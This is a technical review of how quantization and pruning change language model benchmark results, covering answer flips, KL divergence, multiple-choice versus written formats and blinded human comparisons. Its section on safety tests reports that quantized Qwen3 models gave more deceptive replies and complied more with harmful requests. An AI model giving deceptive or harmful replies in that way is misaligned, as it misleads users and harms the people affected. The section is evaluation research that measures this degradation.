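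### KL divergence as a test score

Flips depend on an answer key and register only changes large enough to alter the model's choice. Dutta and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting KL divergence, which has neither limit. If p is the baseline's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's, the divergence at one position is

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

They calculated this divergence at every token of every answer option, then averaged it over tokens, options and questions. The divergence at a position is never negative, so a gain at one token cannot cancel a loss at another, as it can in perplexity.

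Across the paper's combinations of model and method, KL divergence and flips on MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.981, where 1 would mean that both measures put the versions in exactly the same order. But the size of the divergence on a single question doesn't determine whether the answer flips. In the earlier refusal example, a divergence of about 0.001 was enough to reverse the model's choice. If the probabilities of two options move from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.51 and 0.49, the divergence is much larger, at 0.016, but the answer stays the same.

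KL figures are also hard to compare between reports. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* covers 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. When two copies of one model ran on the same text, the copy with the lower KL almost always had fewer changed top choices. Across different models and texts, KL ranked 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order. The paper recommends a simpler measure, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original model's probabilities and the copy's. It ranked 1.3% of such pairs in the wrong order, and a total variation of 0.05 usually means that about 5% of top choices have changed.

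### Is a changed answer a worse answer?

Flips and KL divergence measure how different two models are, and a different answer is not necessarily worse. Dutta and colleagues accept this, calling flips "only a warning" that may or may not be followed by visible degradation. They still count flips, arguing that compression is supposed to produce a copy of the baseline, not just a model with the same score.

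*HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit computation for Ascend chips, counts losses separately from gains. It argues that gains are often accidents on borderline questions, whereas each loss shows that the model has lost a reliable capability. The claim about gains is convincing, but the same reasoning weakens the claim about losses, because most losses also occur on borderline questions, where the baseline's right answer was partly luck. Flips on questions where the baseline was confident are better candidates for lost capability, and these are rare. In the tests by Blagojevich and Sunderland, NVFP4 changed 28 of the 19,233 answers in which the 27B baseline had at least 90% confidence, and Q4_K_M changed four.

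The most detailed case against treating distance as damage comes from Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*. They work at ByteShape, which publishes quantized models. They point out that a change in score depends on two things, the number of flips and the share of them that are improvements:

change in score = flips × (2 × share improved − 1) / number of questions

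Researchers tested 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another on tasks such as coding, mathematics and following instructions. Across all versions, higher KL divergence went with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for the first model and −0.86 for the second. Among the versions closest to the baseline, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. KL divergence still correlated with the number of flips in this group (0.94 and 0.55), but it did not reliably indicate whether the flips were improvements.

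The weak correlations are less striking than they look. The result is partly circular because the researchers drew the group's boundary where the correlation stopped being significant. They then redrew it to include every version that kept at least 99% of the baseline's score, and got correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But the scores of versions selected this way differ so little that any measure would have little to predict. The study supports using KL to reject badly damaged versions, not to choose among good ones.

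Compressed models with the same KL divergence can differ widely in accuracy. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* compares two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed top choices. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8 points.

Neutral flips can still matter to whoever deploys the model. A company that has checked the baseline's answers on its own cases cannot assume that the compressed model will give the same ones, even if both models are equally accurate. Answers on a bias test can also change without changing the overall score, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

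### Flips and the quality of writing

To test whether flips are accompanied by worse writing, Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten. The uncompressed Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The loss was greater on the follow-ups, where the model has to build on its own first answer. With 4-bit GPTQ, the score fell from 7.50 to 7.21 on first questions and from 7.35 to 6.39 on follow-ups.

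Results for the smaller models were less consistent. The SmoothQuant version of Llama 2 13B scored 0.35 points higher than its baseline, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's marking. Noise of that size could also explain every loss they found for Yi 34B, the largest of which was 0.33. The six losses for Llama 2 70B are mostly bigger, but they are all measured against the same baseline score, so one lucky baseline run would make every compressed version look worse. This may have happened, because the 8-bit GPTQ version scored 0.21 points below the baseline on MT-Bench despite having flips on only 0.26% of MMLU questions.

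The researchers also read the answers themselves, comparing the baseline Llama 2 70B with its 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes versions. They found problems on about 30 questions and published ten examples. The 4-bit model wrote a string of sentences with the second word capitalised when asked to begin every sentence with the letter A. It also included some books from 1954 when asked for books published after 1980. The researchers concluded that both compressed models were significantly worse than the baseline, even though their MMLU accuracy was within one point of it.

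This reading was not blinded, and the researchers call it subjective and possibly unrepresentative. In one example, the question was what happens to a satellite's orbit if its speed decreases, and they judged both the baseline's answer and its explanation to be correct. The answer was right, but the explanation has the satellite's potential energy staying constant as it climbs, which is impossible. Readers who did not know which model had written the explanation might have marked it down.

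### Where perplexity gets the order wrong

Averages can also hide differences between types of task. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. Some were classification tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence, and the rest were mostly numerical questions about company reports and tables. The baseline had a perplexity of 7.22 on WikiText and averaged 65.4 on the classification tasks and 62.7 on the others.

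| Method | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | −0.2 (a gain) | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Plain rounding, 4-bit | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the six methods correctly for classification. For numerical questions, it ranks GPTQ above AWQ, although GPTQ lost three times as many points and did worse on all four tests in the group. Only one of the six methods is misplaced, and perplexity still separates quantization from pruning. But a team using perplexity to choose between the two 4-bit methods would have picked the wrong one for numerical questions.

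As in Kurt's benchmarks, the two groups differ in form as well as subject, since the model chose among listed labels for classification but wrote out its answers to the numerical questions. Heavy pruning certainly impaired its writing. The most damaged version reached the 2,048-token limit on about 45% of its written answers, compared with under 4% for the baseline, mostly because it repeated itself or went off track.

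An earlier study, *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance* (Khanal and Capone, 2024), found a wider gap between perplexity and written answers. When half the weights of Llama 2 7B were removed with SparseGPT, perplexity rose by 1.4%, while a score for word overlap with the reference answers fell by 34% on the same 5,000 examples. However, the baseline was also poor at this task, matching the reference answer exactly only 2.4% of the time. At low levels of pruning, removing the smallest weights improved the scores, although the model's probabilities had moved away from the baseline's.

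### Errors that do not reach the final score

In the studies of flips, losses disappear from the average because gains offset them. Agents are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software, and their errors can increase without any offsetting gains and still leave the score unchanged. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested agents on simulated customer-service conversations. In the telephone-company version, the agent and the simulated customer each have their own commands, and a common mistake is the agent issuing a command that only the customer can use, such as switching on airplane mode.

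Quantizing Gemma-4-31B to 4 bits lowered its success rate in 456 of these conversations only slightly, from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its commands that were not on its own list rose from 19.5% to 38.3% (from 649 to 1,646 commands). Nearly all of these were mistakes that the baseline also made, and only three were commands that the baseline had never tried. Jang and colleagues suggest that compression changes choices that were already close, as in the top-margin explanation, but they did not record the probabilities needed to test this.

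The success rate held up because the benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed commands, which usually gives the agent time to recover. Both versions went on to succeed in 55% of the conversations that had at least one failed command. The researchers calculated from the recorded conversations that allowing only two failures would have widened the gap between the baseline and the 4-bit version from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They did not rerun the agents under that limit, and the agents might behave differently under it. A second test also suggests that the errors made success less likely. When the researchers had the software remind the 4-bit agent of its available commands after each failure, the share of invalid commands fell to 2.9% and the success rate rose to 71.3%.

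The agents' error rates rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task type, and one of those increases was just from 0.26% to 1.21%. A high baseline error rate did not reliably predict a large increase. A smaller Gemma model started at 19.3%, almost the same as Gemma-4-31B, but rose only to 23.1%, which was not a statistically significant change.

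## Choosing a listed answer compared with writing one

The effect of format is clearest when the same model answers the same questions by choosing and by writing.

Even without compression, a model often writes a different answer from the option it gives the highest probability. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models lettered MMLU questions and let them write a reply. The letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the written choice on 51.4% of the questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.2% for Llama-2-70B-Chat. One reason is that chat models often begin with a word such as "Sure" instead of a letter. First-token scoring can underrate a model. The smaller Llama scored 34.9% by this method and 41.0% on its written answers. The method can also hide refusals, as it still counted the smaller Llama as answering questions in the moral scenarios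 section when the model had refused all of them in writing.

*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) found similar disagreements in ten models, including disagreements between two ways of scoring the listed options. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers are more robust than first-token choices when testers alter the questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that several models change rank when they write their answers without seeing any options.

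*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) measured how often uncompressed models can choose the right answer after failing to write it. The questions were factual, such as which country a person is a citizen of. When a model wrote a wrong answer, Rana checked whether it picked the right one from four options in at least three of four orderings. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 60% of its wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B for 54% and Gemma-2-9B for 52%. Llama-3.2-1B did so for only 6%, about what guessing would produce. This kind of failure is therefore common without compression, and the question is whether compression makes it more common.

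### The same questions in three formats

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half of the eight billion weights in Qwen3-8B. They tested the model before and after pruning on 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a set of factual questions, each with a passage of text. They used three formats. In open generation, the model read the passage and the question and wrote a short answer. In the second format, the prompt also listed the right answer and three wrong ones, but the model still wrote its reply. The third format was likelihood-scored multiple choice.

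The main analysis covers only questions that the uncompressed model got right in both the first and third formats. After pruning, the model could still select the right answer but could no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Overall accuracy in open generation fell by 21.3 points in Swahili but only 1.1 points in English, so gains on other questions probably offset most of the English losses, as they do in counts of flips.

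One question was "When were the Azores discovered?" The uncompressed model wrote "Around 1427", which matched the answer key. The pruned model wrote "the 15th century". Pruning had moved the first token of the expected answer down to third place among possible next tokens, but the pruned model still gave the right option the highest likelihood in the multiple-choice version.

Wen and colleagues count the pruned model's reply as wrong, but 1427 is in the 15th century, so the reply is vague rather than false. Their program accepted an answer only if it contained the expected wording. Some of the measured loss may therefore be a change in phrasing or precision, although a user who wanted the year would still have received a worse answer.

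Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare between formats that start at different levels. Wen and colleagues therefore divided each drop by the accuracy that the format had to lose. Multiple-choice accuracy, for example, fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model lost 3.2 of the 65 points above chance, or 0.05. The average normalised drops were:

| Format | Options shown | Model writes | Normalised drop |
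|---|---|---|---|
| Open generation | no | yes | 0.21 |
| Writing with options listed | yes | yes | 0.10 |
| Likelihood-scored multiple choice | yes | no | 0.05 |

The middle row separates two differences that most comparisons combine. Showing the options reduced the drop by 0.11, and scoring by likelihood instead of having the model write an answer reduced it by a further 0.05. About two thirds of the gap came from giving the model the answers to choose from.

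A list of options might help just by showing what kind of answer the tester expects. To check this, the researchers left the right answer off the list. Written accuracy was 46.9% with no options, 42.2% with three wrong options and 32.1% with four unrelated ones, but 75.8% when the list included the right answer. They also tried wrong options that were spelled more like the right one. With these, multiple-choice accuracy was 85.0% before pruning and 82.1% after. The share of questions for which the pruned model could select the right answer but not write it hardly changed, from 27.2% to 26.5%.

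Even the harder wrong options were answers to other questions, so the right answer was probably the only option that appeared in the passage. Despite these controls, a model could often find it by matching words, without understanding the question.

### Demoted or lost?

Wen and colleagues argue that pruning usually lowers the right answer's rank instead of erasing the answer. On questions where the pruned model could select the right answer but not write it, the first token of the expected answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. On questions that the uncompressed model had already got wrong, the median rank was 17.

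An answer that is no longer the model's top choice after pruning might reappear if the software explores more possibilities than greedy generation does. The researchers tried beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step, and also drew ten random samples per question. Pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among the ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Of the 560 questions that the pruned model got wrong with greedy generation, beam search found a right answer for 20.2% and sampling for 30.2%. Both rates were roughly double those for the questions that the uncompressed model got wrong.

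This is good evidence that the pruned model could still produce many of the correct answers, but that would not help a user, who sees one reply and cannot tell which of ten is right. Most of the 560 failures also had little to do with pruning, since the uncompressed model's accuracy implies about 478 failures on the same 900 questions.

Adding one worked example to the prompt helped more in some languages than in others:

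| Language | Share the pruned model could select but no longer write | Accuracy lost to pruning, no example (points) | Accuracy lost to pruning, one example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 | 7.5 |

The improvement fits both demotion and a simpler account in which pruning changed how the model phrased its answers and the example restored the expected style. Neither account explains the Bengali results well. Bengali had the largest share of answers that the model could select but not write, yet the example recovered little of the loss, and ten samples recovered only 12% of the failures.

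Because the prompts included the passage, the test mostly measured whether the model could find an answer in a text and phrase it as expected. The results are little evidence of whether pruning erases facts from a model's memory. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) had earlier argued in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* that compression displaces knowledge without destroying it. Their best evidence from a 3-bit Llama model is weak support for this claim, because specially trained prompts raised the model's average on nine tests only from 57.6% to 58.8%. Retraining with added weights raised it slightly less.

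The gap between selecting and writing also appeared in other pruned models. After pruning, Mistral-7B-Instruct could still select but no longer write 38.7% of the answers it had previously got right in both formats. The figure was 49.6% for Phi-3-mini and 28.1% for Qwen3-8B. Within the Qwen3 family, only the 8- and 14-billion-weight versions clearly lost more in open generation than in multiple choice. The smaller ones lost at least as much in multiple choice, so their multiple-choice scores would have shown the damage. Pruning with calibration text in all nine languages instead of English alone raised accuracy in both formats but barely changed the gap between them. Wen and colleagues did not test quantization, milder pruning or long answers.

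### Why a list of options helps

A multiple-choice list helps partly because the right answer has to beat only three others, rather than every continuation the model might write. In the Azores example, the answer that overtook "Around 1427" was "the 15th century", which was almost certainly not on the list.

By the formula for reversals in *The Vulnerability Window*, a rival that trails the right token by twice the typical compression error has a 2.3% chance of overtaking it. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one such rival overtakes it is 6.7% with three rivals and 37% with 20. The risk grows with the number of close rivals, although real errors are not independent and most tokens are far behind the leader. When a model writes an answer, this risk recurs at every token.

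In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. They found that pruning barely changed the direction of the logit vector but changed the resulting probabilities much more, and they argue that this amplification ruins generated text. The amplification could matter when the software samples tokens at random, but it cannot explain failures under greedy generation, because converting logits into probabilities never changes which token ranks highest.

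Removing eight attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, left Mistral-7B-Instruct's average on five multiple-choice tests almost unchanged (69.3% before, 69.8% after), but its average on five tests that required written answers fell from 22.3% to 13.2%. The written tests included mathematics and programming, which the multiple-choice tests mostly did not, so the subject may account for much of the difference.

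Other pruning experiments suggest that the subject being tested matters a great deal. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers that the original models had written. A Llama model regained about 90% of its original performance on likelihood-scored tests but only 63.4% on written ones. This gap may not be due to format alone, because the pruned models also lost accuracy on arithmetic that required no written solution. The researchers tested sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 by comparing the probabilities of the ten digits, which amounts to multiple choice with ten options. Average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered only to 51.1% after retraining. The models had lost some of their ability to do arithmetic,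 which would damage their written solutions however well they wrote. In contrast, removing a single layer usually had little effect on written summaries.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports an even clearer exception, in which a written test was less sensitive to compression than a multiple-choice one. Removing layers from Llama 2 70B immediately lowered its scores on both GSM8K, where the model writes its answer, and HellaSwag, where it chooses one. Scores on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning stayed fairly flat at first.

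### Quantization and safety tests

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested quantized models for capability and safety. They compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B with an 8-bit version and two 4-bit versions, one made with AWQ and one in INT4 format. Some benchmarks used likelihood scoring, and others had the models write replies, which an automated judge labelled.

The table gives the baseline score and the change in percentage points. The last two tests measure how often the model gives deceptive or harmful replies, so a higher score on them is worse.

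| Test | Format | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (expert science) | likelihood | 37.3 | +2.3 | +1.3 | −1.7 |
| MMLU | likelihood | 71.6 | +0.3 | −1.2 | −4.4 |
| ARC | likelihood | 49.7 | −0.7 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | likelihood | 42.0 | +1.7 | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | likelihood | 51.5 | −0.7 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | likelihood | 68.2 | +1.8 | −3.2 | −5.4 |
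| InFoBench (following instructions) | written | 83.3 | −3.0 | −5.7 | −1.0 |
| WildChat (ordinary user requests) | written | 66.0 | −3.3 | −3.7 | −8.3 |
| DeceptionBench | written | 42.7 | +4.3 | +2.7 | +11.0 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | written | 14.7 | −1.3 | −3.7 | +4.3 |

The results of the likelihood-scored safety tests only partly matched those of the written ones. Under INT4, deception and compliance with harmful requests rose, while scores on BBQ and ETHICS fell and the TruthfulQA score hardly changed. The BBQ and ETHICS scores fell about as much as those on MMLU and ARC, so a tester could easily have read the drops as a general loss of ability. With 8-bit quantization and AWQ, the BBQ score improved while deception rose.

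Many of these changes may be noise. Each written test used 300 samples, with no repeat runs or confidence intervals. If the samples were independent, the 95% margin for the INT4 change would be about 8 points on DeceptionBench and 6 on SORRY-Bench. The rise in deception exceeds its margin, but the rise in compliance with harmful requests does not. The prompts for the written tests also included five worked examples, while those for the likelihood-scored tests had none. No question appeared in both formats, so the results cannot show that compression caused damage that appears when a model writes an answer but not when it chooses one.

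The gap was much wider for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Under INT4, its likelihood-scored results changed by −2.6 points on BBQ, −4.3 on ETHICS and +3.0 on TruthfulQA, while its recorded compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6% and its score on a written programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. A team that looked only at the likelihood-scored results would have missed how badly the model had deteriorated. All the tests of this model used five worked examples.

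Much of that collapse was in the model's ability to write coherently. Agnihotri and colleagues classed a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats, and the share of SORRY-Bench replies in this class rose from 3.1% to 42%. In one example, the model answered a request for an insult by repeating variations on the word "insinuating". Such replies are failures but are not dangerous, and the published figures do not show how many of the replies that the judge newly counted as compliant contained anything harmful.

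Damage this severe is unusual at 4 bits in larger models. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 800 evaluations, in which 4-bit models with 7 to 14 billion weights kept between 87% and 99% of their above-chance performance. With GPTQ at 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B kept 81% and Qwen3-0.6B kept 71%. Large differences between types of task appeared at 3 bits, where models kept more of their common-sense reasoning than of their knowledge or mathematics.

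### Longer inputs

Damage from compression can go undetected with short prompts, even when the model writes its answers. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with two 8-bit and three 4-bit methods. In RULER, one of their benchmarks, the model must find a piece of information in a long text and write it down. With texts of 8,000 tokens, every method scored close to the baseline. At 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the 8-bit methods lost less than 5 points on average, but some 4-bit models lost far more. Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.2 points with 4-bit GPTQ and 30.7 with NF4. The task and answer format were the same at every length, so this comparison isolates the effect of length much better than most studies isolate the effect of format.

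The average losses across all the benchmarks were 0.2 points for an 8-bit floating-point format, 0.8 for 8-bit GPTQ, 1.8 for AWQ, 2.7 for 4-bit GPTQ and 6.9 for NF4. The largest single loss was 59 points, for Llama-3.1-70B with NF4 on a 26-language version of the retrieval test. Qwen-2.5-72B, a model of similar size, gained 0.6 points with the same method on the same test, so the 59-point loss is specific to one combination of model and method and isn't typical of 4-bit quantization.

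Compression reduced performance less on tasks with long outputs than on tasks with long inputs. When the models wrote biographies, the 4-bit methods lowered factual accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points on average. When they wrote stories to a list of requirements, the share of requirements they met fell by 1.8 points with the 8-bit floating-point format and changed by no more than one point with the other methods. As before, behaviour also changed in a way the averages don't show. Llama-3.1-70B wrote biographies with no checkable claims 29% of the time at 16 bits and 52% of the time with NF4.

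Mekala and colleagues scored all the outputs with software. They kept the outputs short, typically 250 to 650 tokens, because they considered automated scoring unreliable for very long text. They warn that without human raters, their tests may have missed subtle errors in logic or in following instructions.

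## Blinded human comparisons of original and compressed models

The best-known evidence that benchmarks understate the damage from compression comes from people who compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Marchisio and colleagues reported in 2024 that an average drop of 1.7% on automatic tests in Japanese "corresponds to a 16.0% drop reported by human evaluators". In French, the drop was 0.3% on automatic tests and 16.6% in human evaluations. These figures exaggerate the gap, but the raters did prefer the original model to its 4-bit version overall.

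Raters compared Command R+, a Cohere chat model with 103 billion weights, with three quantized versions of it. They used two sets of 150 prompts in each of five languages (English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean). Cohere designed the first set to be harder than public benchmarks, and human translators put it into the other languages. The second set came from Dolly, a public collection of easier prompts, and was machine-translated. People corrected the French and Spanish translations but not the Japanese and Korean ones. Blinding the raters avoided the main weakness of Dutta and colleagues' reading of MT-Bench answers.

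The table gives the human results on the paper's scale, (win rate − 50) / 50, so negative figures favour the original model.

| Prompts | Version | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 8-bit weights | −7.4% | +0.6% | +7.4% | −12.0% | −4.0% |
| Harder | 8-bit weights and activations (SmoothQuant) | −9.4% | −7.4% | −2.0% | +4.0% | +6.6% |
| Harder | 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | −16.6% | −4.6% | −16.0% | −4.6% | −7.4% |
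| Dolly | 8-bit weights | +0.6% | −5.4% | +12.0% | 0.0% | −6.0% |
| Dolly | 8-bit weights and activations (SmoothQuant) | −7.4% | −8.6% | 0.0% | −3.4% | +2.0% |
| Dolly | 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | −9.4% | −1.4% | +2.6% | −8.0% | −10.0% |

On the harder prompts, raters in all five languages preferred the original to the 4-bit version. But Japanese raters preferred the version with 8-bit weights to the original on both sets of prompts, by 7.4% and 12.0%. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model's Japanese that much, so chance probably had a large effect on the individual figures.

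### What a 16% drop means

The paper's appendix gives the 4-bit version's raw win rates on the harder prompts as 41.7% in French and 42.0% in Japanese. All 30 win rates in the appendix correspond to a whole or half number of wins out of 150, which suggests that each pair of answers got one rating and that a tie counted as half a win. In French, the 4-bit version had 62.5 wins and the original had 87.5. The paper's figure of about −17% is the difference, −25, divided by the 150 comparisons.

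The automatic figure is the average percentage change across six test scores. In Japanese, the 4-bit version's score changed by −7.9% on school mathematics, −2.5% on the translated MMLU, +2.6% on translation into Japanese and −0.7% on translation into English. On the two tests of replying in the right language, it changed by −1.2% and −0.3%. The automatic tests therefore showed a sizeable loss in mathematics, but averaging it with the other five results gave an overall change of only −1.7%.

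The mathematics result can be put on the raters' scale by imagining a rater who compares two solutions to each problem, prefers the correct one if only one is correct, and otherwise declares a tie. The 4-bit version's wins minus its losses, as a share of all comparisons, would then equal the difference in accuracy. Accuracy in Japanese fell from 63.0% to 58.0%, which gives −5%. The same calculation for MMLU gives −1.6%. The human figure of −16% is still a larger drop than either, but the contrast with −5% is much less dramatic than with −1.7%.

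Win rates also measure how often people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. If every answer from the compressed model were slightly but noticeably worse, the model would lose every comparison and score −100%, even though the difference might matter little to users. The raters' five-point scores could have shown the size of the difference, but the published results omit them.

### How much could be chance?

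For two equally good models, the standard error of a win rate from 150 comparisons is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) = 4.1 percentage points

or 8.2 points on the paper's scale. Ties would make it slightly smaller. The French and Japanese results for the 4-bit version are both about two standard errors below 50%. In 30 comparisons between equally good models, one or two results would typically be that far from 50% by chance. The paper's headline figures are the two largest of its 30 human results, and selecting the largest results tends to exaggerate an effect.

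Combining all languages and both sets of prompts gives 1,500 comparisons for each quantized version and reduces the standard error to 1.3 points. The version with 8-bit weights won 49.3% of its comparisons, the SmoothQuant version 48.7% and the 4-bit version 46.2%. Chance could easily explain the first two results. The third is 2.9 standard errors below 50%, so it probably reflects a real preference for the original. This calculation somewhat overstates the certainty of the result because it treats all 1,500 comparisons as independent, even though the harder prompts were the same in every language.

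The human results do not show which languages suffered most. The ten win rates for the 4-bit version have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 or so expected from chance alone. The 4-bit version won 45.7% of comparisons in English and 46.4% in the other four languages, which gives no evidence that English suffered less. The paper's conclusion that quantization does more damage in languages with non-Latin scripts comes from its automatic tests.

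### Harder prompts or better judges?

Even if the gap between human and automatic results is real, it could come from the raters' prompts, which were harder, called for open-ended answers and covered different subjects. The 4-bit version won 45.1% of comparisons on the harder prompts and 47.4% on Dolly, a difference of less than one standard error, which is too small to isolate the effect of difficulty.

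The study also provides very little evidence about likelihood scoring, because at least five of the six automatic scores were based on text the model generated. The sixth, MMLU, may have been too, since the researchers report running it at a temperature of 0, a setting that matters only when a model generates text.

Marchisio and colleagues did test whether the type of judge mattered. They gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-4 and to a reward model, which simulates human preferences. These are the results for the 4-bit version on the harder prompts:

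| Language | Average of automatic tests | Human raters | GPT-4 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | −16.6% | −10.5% | −17.0% |
| Spanish | −0.5% | −4.6% | −16.6% | +2.0% |
| Japanese | −1.7% | −16.0% | −15.3% | 0.0% |
| Korean (no mathematics test) | −0.6% | −4.6% | −5.8% | −15.6% |
| Average | −0.8% | −10.5% | −12.1% | −7.7% |

The judges disagreed about individual languages. In Spanish, GPT-4's judgements showed the largest loss, while the reward model's scores showed a small gain. But on average, both automated judges preferred the original about as strongly as people did. The gap in the headline figures therefore appears when either people or software directly compare two open-ended answers, and doesn't depend on people noticing faults that software misses. The agreement is not independent confirmation, however, because an unlucky batch of answers from the 4-bit version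 would have affected all three judges.

A cruder 4-bit version, which used one scale for each column of weights instead of one for each small group, provides stronger evidence. Its average across the automatic tests fell by only 2.5%, though its mathematics score again fell further, by 8.8%. GPT-4 scored it at −25.9% on the harder prompts and the reward model at −21.2%. GPT-4's figure means a win rate of 37% in about 600 comparisons, roughly six standard errors below 50%. People did not rate this version, so the clearest gap in the study is between benchmarks and automated judges.

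People mildly preferred the original Command R+ to a good 4-bit version, a difference that looked negligible in an average of benchmark scores. The data do not support the headline claim that people perceive ten or fifty times as much damage as benchmarks detect.

### Benchmarks and public votes at 8 bits

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about quantization. They ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and described an 8-bit floating-point format as "essentially lossless". On standard benchmarks that included likelihood-scored tests and tests with written answers, the 8-bit versions kept an average of 99.75% of the original score and the 4-bit versions kept 99.36%.

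They also used Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares each version's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of a third model. The table gives each version's win rate.

| Model size | 16-bit original | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 25.8% | 26.8% | 27.2% | 24.0% |
| 70 billion | 57.0% | 57.7% | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| 405 billion | 67.4% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 66.5% |

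The 95% confidence intervals of the original model and its quantized versions overlapped at every size. All three 4-bit versions scored 0.7 to 1.8 points lower than their originals, which is compatible with a small real loss. The results therefore conflict with those of Marchisio and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Neither study found a clear loss at 8 bits, and comparing the original and quantized versions with a third model is a less direct way to detect a small difference than comparing them with each other.

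Kurtić and colleagues also measured how closely the quantized models' answers resembled the originals' when both used greedy decoding. Word overlap, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70 for the two larger models and 0.62 for the smallest. Scores for similarity of meaning were about 0.95. The researchers took these results as evidence that quantized models write high-quality answers, but similarity is a poor measure of quality, because an answer with one wrong digit can be almost identical to the correct one and a good paraphrase may share few of its words. The study had no human raters of its own and left multilingual use to future work.

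Tests of 4-bit methods by Kurtić and colleagues also show that an average score can hide a difference in writing. GPTQ and AWQ were within 0.4 points of each other on the standard benchmarks, but GPTQ did better on chat and programming tasks, by 2.9 points for the 8-billion-weight model and 0.8 for the 70-billion-weight one. They attribute GPTQ's lead partly to careful tuning and better calibration data. Ye, Hazra and colleagues found that AWQ did better on numerical questions about finance, so neither method is always better.

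For human evidence on 8-bit models, the best source is a public website. Visitors to LMArena, now called Arena, enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and the difference d between two models' ratings predicts how often the first should win:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gave the 16-bit Llama 3.1 405B a rating of 1337 after 10,702 votes and its 8-bit floating-point version a rating of 1332 after 16,287 votes. Each rating had a margin of 6 points. By the formula, the 8-bit version would win 49.3% of direct comparisons with the original. If the two margins are independent, the plausible range is about 48.1% to 50.5%. This estimate is more precise than the one Marchisio and colleagues got from 1,500 comparisons, and it suggests that any average loss is small.

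Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from votes on these two models. Kurtić and colleagues describe the 8-bit version as near-lossless. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, describe a "notable performance drop", citing ratings of 1293 for the original and 1277 for the 8-bit version on coding, and 1282 and 1275 on long prompts. These gaps imply that the 8-bit version would win 47.7% and 49.0% of comparisons with the original. Zhang and colleagues selected two categories and gave no margins of error, so their figures are weak evidence of a loss. They were also arguing for their own compression method, which reproduces the original's output exactly. A real loss confined to coding would still matter to programmers, even if it barely affected the overall rating.

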